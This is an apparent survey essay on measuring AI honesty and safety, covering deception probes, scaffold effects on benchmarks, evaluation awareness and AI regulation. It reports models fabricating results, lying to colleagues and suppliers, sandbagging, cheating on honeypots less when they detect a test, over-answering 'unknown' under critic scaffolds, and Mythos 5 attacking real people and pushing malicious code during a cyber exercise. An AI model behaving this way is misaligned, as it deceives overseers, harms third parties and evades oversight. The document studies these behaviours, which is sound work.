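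A tester can use a model's internal vectors to check for honesty without relying on the model's own account. When a model serves only as a feature extractor, it writes no statements, so a tester can only train a classifier to recognise vectors that go with honesty or deception elsewhere. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on 1,500 runs of Qwen3-14B, half honest and half deceptive, in tasks modelled on the broken-file study. They used only vectors from before the agent's behaviour revealed the outcome. On 500 new runs the classifier reached an AUC of 0.89, and a version that ignored the last seven steps before that point did about as well. Shifting the vectors towards the honest average turned 56.0% of selected deceptive runs into honest ones.

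The vectors predict the outcome well in advance, so a purely random slip is unlikely. But the detector could be picking up confusion, or a habit of continuing after errors, rather than awareness that the report will be false. A tester could distinguish these by training a classifier on something narrower, such as whether a file has opened, using only honest runs. If the classifier still indicates "not opened" while the agent describes the file's contents, the model internally represents that the file hasn't opened but writes as if it had.

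Anthropic has published one apparent example of a model knowingly fabricating a result, from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a chat with no way to run code, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. A second model, which Anthropic uses to translate internal vectors into plain English, described the first model at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Such descriptions may be unreliable, but the example suggests that knowing fabrication occurs and doesn't require tools. It doesn't show how often this happens, partly because Anthropic was looking mostly at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged.

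### Promises and secrets

Several studies compare what a model commits to with what it then chooses. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. They then gave the models such a conflict in one of 12 regulated fields and pushed back on the first decision. Over 5,760 runs, all three models' promises to comply scored at or near the top of a five-point scale, but their decisions under pressure differed, significantly for some pairs of models. Because the promises were similarly firm, they could not be used to predict which model would comply.

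A broken promise of this kind need not be dishonest, because the model may have mispredicted its own behaviour. The study also compares a general statement with a specific choice, both made in text, and involves no tool use.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games where players announce a move and then choose one in private. In a simple made-up version of one game, three players each have five tokens. They keep as many as they like and contribute the rest, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally among all three. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 7.5. If one player announces five but contributes none, that player gets 10 and the other two get 5 each. The liar gains while the group's total falls from 22.5 to 20, so Shi and colleagues would class this as a selfish lie.

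On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, but the researchers had assigned the announcements. A model that breaks a promise it didn't choose to make hasn't said anything it believes is false, so the figure measures how much weight models give to an announcement more than how honest they are. Most of the models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues argue that models would probably break their own promises too, but a model that chooses its announcement might choose one it means to keep. A tester could check this by asking the model privately what it plans to play, letting it make its own announcement, and comparing both with the move it makes.

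*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a staffing experiment that is closer to office work. In a simulated company chat, agents acting for four employees staffed a project. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had confided to colleagues that they would not work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. Nobody told the agents to lie, and when the chair asked for reasons, each woman's agent could give the real one, invent another, decline to explain or stop objecting.

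Of the 135 agents on open models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 (79%) gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed that Alice was well suited to the other job, although she had written privately that she was unprepared for it. Others gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason. A test like MASK would score the second kind of answer as honest, because no single statement contradicts a belief. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim was not false.

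One sentence in the deployer's prompt can determine how candid an agent is. When the prompt didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed the real reason. A standard confidentiality instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%. A lower figure is not worse in itself, because keeping such a secret is often right.

One objection to evidence from games and simulated offices is that the model is only playing a part. In a vending-machine simulation that the company Andon Labs ran for Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (Mythos 5 with extra safeguards) falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But it refused to commit insurance fraud in the same simulation, so it did not treat everything there as permitted.

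A tester could help settle this by running the same task twice, once with a statement that nothing in it is real and once with convincing signs that it will affect real people. The tester would also have to check whether the model believed what it was told in each version. If the lies disappear in the realistic version, they were mostly role-play. The false reports from real coding sessions already show that the problem occurs outside games, although many of them may well be honest mistakes.

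### Search and reasoning time

Web search could change how often a model guesses, but neither of these system cards compares the same factual questions with and without it. All their factual tests are closed-book. On one of them, AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic summarises such results with a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The net score would not be enough to compare results with and without search, as a made-up example with 100 questions shows.

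| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| With search | 80 | 12 | 8 | 68 | 60% |

The guessing rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. With search, the model gives fewer wrong answers, but when it fails to find the right answer, it admits less often that it doesn't know.

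The closest comparison comes from two versions of a test involving an unfamiliar command-line program. When Mythos 5 had no way to look up the right command, it never gave a confident wrong answer. When it had tools and the user gave it a subtly wrong example, it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the example first and correct itself afterwards. The two versions of the test used different prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to the tools alone.

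The evidence on how reasoning affects honesty is better. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (March 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise by crediting a teammate for an analysis. They measured each model's preference before any reasoning, from the probabilities of the two options, and again after it had reasoned for 1 to 64 sentences. Without reasoning, the models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them significantly more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. The effect appeared in several families of open models and in Gemini 3 Flash.

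The arguments in the reasoning do not seem to fully explain this. When Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict a model's choice from its reasoning, it was right about 97% of the time for honest choices but only about 53%, close to chance, for deceptive ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal vectors also changed deceptive choices far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues think deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of the model's internal space, so almost any extra processing tends to move the model out of them.

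Choosing an option in a dilemma is still very different from reporting on one's own work. The staffing agents misled their colleagues despite reasoning, and Mythos 5.1 recognised in its reasoning that claims were false, then repeated them. But the same models might have lied more without reasoning, so neither case shows that it failed to help. Guo and colleagues' broken-file tasks would be a good way to test whether reasoning helps, by having the same model answer at once, after brief reasoning and after long reasoning.

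## How much of the change comes from the test itself?

Many comparisons between a chat model and an agent change both how the model is used and how it is tested. Rodríguez and colleagues, for example, scored chat answers and tool calls by different methods. A lower score can then come from the model's behaviour, the test or both. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University tried to measure each effect by putting the same questions to the same models in several configurations.

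### The same questions in four configurations

The study tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks. BBQ contains questions about short passages that mention people from different social groups, and the right answer to many of them is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA's questions tend to draw out popular misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, a user describes their views and asks for the model's opinion, and the model gets credit for not simply agreeing. These three are multiple-choice. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

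Each model answered in a single direct call and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. With a critic, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for problems such as bias or flattery, and the first copy may revise it once. With map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call and combines the results. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the 60,112 scored answers.

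Overall, 75.9% of the direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. On TruthfulQA, "safe" means true. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost.

| Model | Safe when answering directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
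| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy test, which had the lowest scores, so its lead is partly an artefact.

ReAct and the critic changed the average by less than one point, well within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for a negligible effect. But ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, and the models used them in only about a quarter of runs. None of these tools could leak a medical record or delete a file, so the result does not conflict with the unsafe tool calls described earlier. It shows that extra reasoning steps and a critic's review hardly change the average score on written questions.

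Some of the individual changes were larger than that average. The critic raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6%, but on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up experiment that suggests why, Gringras sent questions through a chain of four calls and changed only the wording of the review instructions. With the strongest warnings about bias, Mistral's BBQ accuracy was 66.7%, down from 88.7% when it answered directly, while Opus 4.6 lost only 2.3 points. Across the six models, the share of "unknown" answers to questions with a clear answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. BBQ scores those answers as failures, so measured safety falls even though the models have become overcautious rather than more prejudiced.

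### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Map-reduce was the only scaffold with a large average effect, about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. More reasoning did not cause this effect. On a set of 200 questions, asking the models to reason before answering changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

A made-up question in the style of BBQ shows what probably went wrong. Robert and Margaret both attend a class on using smartphones. Who was struggling with the phone: (A) Robert, (B) not answerable, or (C) Margaret? The passage doesn't include this information, so the answer is B. Map-reduce handles the question in three steps.

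1. One call receives the whole question and splits it, perhaps into "What do we know about Robert and Margaret?" and "Who was struggling with the phone?"
2. Separate calls, the workers, answer one sub-question each. They see neither the original question nor its options, so nothing tells them that "not answerable" is an acceptable reply, and one of them may guess Margaret.
3. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers. It may then choose C because that matches what a worker wrote.

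To check this, Gringras recorded the calls in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in half of the inputs to the first call and half of the inputs to the final call, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. Every worker input contained words from the system prompt.

In the next test, five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA through a version of map-reduce that gave every worker the missing answer options and told it to consider them.

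| Model | Safe when answering directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |

Together, the five models regained about 60% of what they had lost. The estimates for single models are rough (GPT-5.2's could be anywhere from 4% to 67%), and the instruction to consider the options may have helped by itself. But a small comparison supports the same conclusion. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 with a version from the widely used toolkit LangChain that also shows workers the original question.

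Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore comes from running a multiple-choice test through a scaffold that discards the choices. Few customers supply lettered options with their questions, so a real product would not fail in quite this way. But it could still lose more important information. For example, if a user mentions being pregnant and then asks about a medicine, a sub-question about the usual dose might leave out the pregnancy.

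### Multiple choice against open answers

Gringras also compared the two question formats. In each of two configurations, five models answered 220 questions twice, once with answer options and once without, for a total of 4,400 answers. Every call received the full question, so this experiment does not reproduce what happened to the workers.

| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference |
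|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (answers that resist the user's view) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions, not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scoring method changed along with the format, so these differences cannot be attributed to removing the options alone. A program read the chosen letters, but a judge model graded the written answers. Some of the gain on BBQ could come from the judge accepting vague answers. Evasive answers to unanswerable questions do not explain most of the gain, because about four-fifths of it came from questions with a clear answer, where accuracy rose from 91.1% to 99.3%. A model audited 30 of the BBQ grades and found none too lenient, but no human has regraded the answers.

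The drop on MMLU is easier to understand, because recognising a right answer is usually easier than recalling it and a few of the questions make little sense without their options. Leaving out three questions whose wording referred to the options reduced the gap for direct answers from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Hiding the answer options for part of the process also affects scores differently from leaving them out entirely, so no single correction for format could cover both. On TruthfulQA, models scored 5.7 points higher without options, but map-reduce, which hides the options from the workers and then asks for a letter, lowered the score by 19.3 points.

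The test format can change which model looks better. When the test gave answer options, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models, scoring 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%. Without options, Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic, scoring 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Either version might be the fairer test. The options include the flattering answer, while a model without them has to write its own reply, as it would in a conversation.

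### Scoring rules that reverse a finding

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* scored refusals with a keyword program that searched for typical phrases. The October 2026 revision uses a judge model, as Gringras originally planned, and four of five exploratory findings turned out to depend on the keyword scoring. For example, DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests softened by 14.2 points under a scaffold when scored by keyword, but moved 3.6 points in the other direction when scored by the judge. The keyword program also flagged leaked information in 39.3% of the scaffolds' intermediate calls, while the judge flagged it in 4.4%.

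The judge is more believable than the keyword program here. A second judge model agreed with it on 94.7% of the answers they both scored. Chance-adjusted agreement between the judge and the keyword program was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Agents write long explanations, and a phrase such as "I cannot" can easily appear in one even when the agent ends up complying.

Scoring can also go wrong when a program only has to read a letter from a multiple-choice answer. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and taking the last letter in its reply instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy in one set of runs from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, a program searching for a single capital letter counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. The error produced a 48-point gap between two toolkits, which fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed it. These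 changes in score come from r, the scoring rule, and some are larger than the effect of any scaffold on the pooled score.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy score hardly changed (33.8% to 34.2%). But Opus 4.6's score fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Both models had the same questions, scaffold and scoring rule, so the difference must come from how each model behaves inside the scaffold.

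Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions, which sometimes repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions and so revealed to the workers what the user wanted to hear. Opus 4.6 passed on such details for 50.4% of the questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when it had passed them on and 46.0% of the time when it had not.

This can explain only part of the difference. If the two models swapped how often they passed on such details, but each kept its own success rates with and without them, Opus 4.6 would score about 39%, still 10 points below its direct score. Llama 4 would score about 24%, 13 points above its direct score. Llama 4 also had much more room to improve, since it started at 11%. The details may matter even less than this calculation suggests, because models may pass them on mainly for questions where they would have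 agreed with the user anyway.

### What the three views can claim

The results give some support to the model view. Opus 4.6 had the highest pooled score of the five models with complete data in all four configurations, so someone choosing among them for average performance would have picked it each time. However, map-reduce cut its lead over the next model from about 12 points to about 2. The sycophancy results fit this view much less well. Opus 4.6 was the best of the five when answering directly but did worse than GPT-5.2 and Mistral under map-reduce.

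Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions, which supports the system view that a tester needs to run the combination somebody will deploy. Map-reduce is weaker evidence for that view. Testing the bare model would have missed a large change, but much of that change came from a mismatch between the scaffold and the test.

The measurement view fits these results best, since changing the format and scoring moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, while ReAct and the critic moved the pooled score by less than one point. Gringras also estimated the generalizability coefficient G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Within that interval, a single combined score could be useless or very good, so the study neither supports basing a deployment decision on such a score nor proves that it is worthless.

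The low value of G has less to do with deployment than it may seem. About 59% of the variation, the largest share, came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy test and 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini. Gringras projects that testing 8 scaffolds on 12 benchmarks would raise G to only 0.51. With five models, none of these figures is precise.

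The study also found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in individual answers, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Gains and losses cancel in such a figure, so scaffolds can still do harm despite the low percentage. For example, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the prompts and the rules for reading answers may happen to suit it. Excluding Opus 4.6, the average loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points, but Gringras asks for a replication with software built using another model. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Each scaffold came with its own internal prompts, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the scaffold's structure. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness,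 sycophancy and refusal, and it is unknown whether tests for deception or dangerous knowledge depend as much on their format.

### Models that notice the test

A question with lettered options looks like an exam question. Gringras suggests that models may have learned to behave well in the settings developers usually test, although the study did not examine training data. A model may also infer that it is being tested, which is known as test recognition, and adjust its behaviour. The score can then be misleading even if nothing is wrong with the format or the scoring rule.

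AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. It also notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. But a model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested or acting differently, just as a careful employee might wonder whether an odd email is a security drill and still handle it like a real one.

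Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal vectors examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the vectors linked the idea of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the card, quotes the card's results: 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

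The figures of 96% and 43% are compatible because they come from different tests and count different things. Neither shows whether recognizing the test made the model behave better or worse, and, as cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. If test recognition influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, the audit would still be a good guide to ordinary use if the model only added a sentence noting its suspicion in nearly all of those transcripts, but badly misleading if it held back from something harmful in half of them.

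Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes as a limitation of its case for safety.

### Voicing suspicion and acting on it

The easiest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model mentions it in its reasoning or answer. By this count, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests significantly more often than earlier models. But the count misses any recognition that a model doesn't mention, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

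A model can also comment on being tested more often for reasons that have little to do with recognising tests. Claude Mythos Preview made such comments about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports Anthropic's explanation that the model refused more often and phrased its refusals differently, while its reasoning about tests changed much less. Internal vectors indicated an unstated suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

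Developers cannot easily remove the habit of mentioning tests by filtering the training data. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested from an early stage of the data, but the model still began to mention it more often as training went on. Even if a developer stopped a model from mentioning tests, the model might still notice them.

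A model may misbehave even when it says it suspects a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from 2026, describes Apollo's tests of Meta's model Muse Spark. The model voiced suspicion more often than any other Apollo had tested, naming Apollo in its reasoning and calling scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". But it still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that it would be deployed. Perhaps it was trying to pass the tests and assumed that this required a low score on some ability.

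*Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* compared refusals in about 32,000 runs of six models, with prompts that resembled either a test or ordinary use. The type of prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than whether the model voiced suspicion of a test in its reasoning. Discarding every run with voiced suspicion would therefore not leave a tester with a sample of natural behaviour. The results are correlations, though, and no single test-like clause had a clear effect when added to a prompt.

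### Changing what the model believes

To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, a tester has to vary recognition and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, the generally released version of Mythos 5.2. The task was a honeypot, a programming environment with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it).

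The newer model therefore behaves much better when it is told outright that this is a test, which its predecessor did not. How it would behave if it were certain that the task was real is harder to work out, because it may have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests too. Let q be the share of unlabelled runs in which it did, and assume that recognising a test has the same effect as reading the extra line. If u is the cheating rate in the other runs, then

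34% = q × 7% + (1 − q) × u.

u is 34% if q is zero, 43% if q is a quarter, and 61% if q is a half. The more tests the model recognises, the further the measured rate falls below u, the rate that matters. Since u cannot exceed 100%, q cannot exceed about 71%, so on this assumption the model did not treat every unlabelled run as a test.

The assumption may be wrong, because a line telling the model that its behaviour is being benchmarked also hints that it should behave well. A tester could compare that line with one saying that the work is real and that a manager will review every step. If cheating fell just as much, the model would be responding to being watched, and a company that visibly monitored its agents might see the same improvement in practice.

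peralice calls the work tentative, and the main comparison covers a single environment. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, which looks like progress in training. But when peralice tried an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had accidental flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned to spot planted temptations, though one task cannot establish it.

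Anthropic has changed models' recognition of tests by suppressing the internal vectors that represent being tested, much as Karvonen and Marks edited the vectors for race. This made behaviour slightly worse in Mythos Preview, and it increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 by more than it had in earlier models. It also raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in another Claude model it reduced voiced suspicion and hardly affected conduct. The effect of recognition therefore seems to vary between models, and researchers cannot simply apply a correction worked out for one model to another.

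A model may still suspect a test after a vector edit, in which case the experiment understates the effect. The edit may also disturb something else, such as general caution, causing the experiment to overstate the effect. Suppressing random directions of the same strength would show how much disturbance to expect.

### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

Recognising a test can make a model look worse rather than better, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos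 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reconstructed the exercise as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

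In these studies, a model may conclude that someone is judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well, as Fable 5.2 did when the prompt included a line to that effect. It may instead conclude that nobody involved is real, which gives it a reason to disregard harm. Most statistics count both conclusions as test recognition, so a single rate such as 96% doesn't show whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

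For the same reason, a developer cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model knew it was in one. The model may also conclude that real people are simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of exercise, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether to credit improved training or test recognition. Testers could help settle this by running the newer models in several versions of the reconstructed exercise, some with obvious signs of a test and others with realistic websites and people who reply. They could then ask a copy of each run whether it believes the targets are real. If the models attacked just as rarely in the versions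 they believed were real, test recognition could not be what restrained them. If the attacks returned as the signs of a test disappeared, the improvement would be largely due to test recognition.

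## Do laws and certificates cover the model or the system?

A regulator has to decide what to examine before choosing a test. It can examine a model, a finished product, or the procedures of the company behind either one. Current laws and standards use all three approaches.

| Regime | What someone examines | Object | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Model | In force and enforceable |
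| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The finished system, for its intended purpose | Product | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports on new models | Developer's procedures | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | Developer's procedures | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Developer's procedures | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |
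| US federal access framework | A model before its release | Model | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Organisation's procedures | Voluntary |
| US medical device rules | A device, for its intended use | Product | In force |

### Models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system once someone adds the other parts, such as a user interface.

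Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. Its provider, usually the developer, must document it and tell those companies about its capabilities and limits. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model for safety with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks it finds, but only if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's individual arithmetic steps.

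A Code of Practice from July 2025 details the rules for models. The code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Code's safety chapter binds providers of models, not providers of systems, but model providers must still consider, as far as they can foresee, the software a model will run in and the computing power it will have there. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what this means for testers. They should bring out as much of the model's capability as they can, for instance by fine-tuning it or adapting its scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget. Their testing must match both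 the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use.

Testers look for the most a model can do when they want to match a skilled attacker, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulated network. They might run the model inside the developer's own coding agent to match expected use. Neither test reproduces the setups of thousands of customers, and the Code does not require that. The Code also concerns a narrow set of harms, four of which every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A bias against some job applicants would seldom count as a systemic risk, so a developer could probably comply fully without measuring it.

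The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer may go without them if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts, or if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one. The second exception applies only if the developer expects no new kinds of threat, finds no higher scores on short capability tests, and knows of no other difference that would raise the risk.

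This shortcut seems sensible for dangerous abilities. It is less safe for refusals, because models that score alike on a test can differ in how well their safeguards last. Llama-2 and Gemma 1.1, for example, scored nearly the same at first, but training on harmless dialogue summaries weakened Llama-2's refusals far more.

### High-risk systems

The Act's rules for a system depend on its use. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Software that screens résumés is high-risk whichever model it contains, and its provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider must also manage risks, check the training and test data for bias, provide for human oversight, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance for its intended purpose.

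For most of these areas, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. The Act sets no numerical limits on measures such as the gap in interview rates between groups. A completed assessment therefore shows that the provider chose a limit and declared that the system met it. Two résumé screeners could both pass with quite different limits.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content. Other high-risk systems, those in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, have until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned.

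For the next year, the Commission can enforce the rules on models while most high-risk products need no assessment under the Act. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, describes the delay as mostly a way to buy time and the changes as more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

### When a customer changes the model

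A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might in theory become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this to exceptional cases, in which the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is instead one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields.

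Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near these thresholds. Training takes roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

operations, and full fine-tuning costs about the same per token, so the comparison comes down to how many tokens each stage uses. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 5 trillion. A customer with 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each would use 10 million, or one 500,000th of that. Yet this model refused far fewer harmful web tasks after Hahm and colleagues had fine-tuned it on harmless ones. The amount of computing is a poor guide to how far safety has changed.

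The one-third figure is only a rule of thumb. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator might decide that a small but dangerous change meets that test. Even then, the customer's duties would cover only the modification.

A different rule applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that anything the developer later builds from the same large pre-training run, including a fine-tuned version, legally remains the same model. Two versions could therefore have different weights and behave differently in tests, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did when a prompt mentioned a benchmark, and still legally be the same model if they share a pre-training run. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring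 developers to update their safety report when further training, new tools or new uses materially change the risk.

The rules for systems are stricter about modification than the rules for models. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer who fine-tunes a résumé screener could therefore need a new conformity assessment, even if the fine-tuning uses far too little compute to make the employer the provider of a new model. This rule covers many cases that the compute threshold misses, but only in high-risk areas.

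### American laws on developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

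The law does not prescribe tests or set a pass mark. The developer even defines how much modification counts as substantial in its own framework. California can penalise a developer for breaking its published rules, but a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework may well comply with the law. The law therefore covers the developer's procedures, although the reports do describe particular models.

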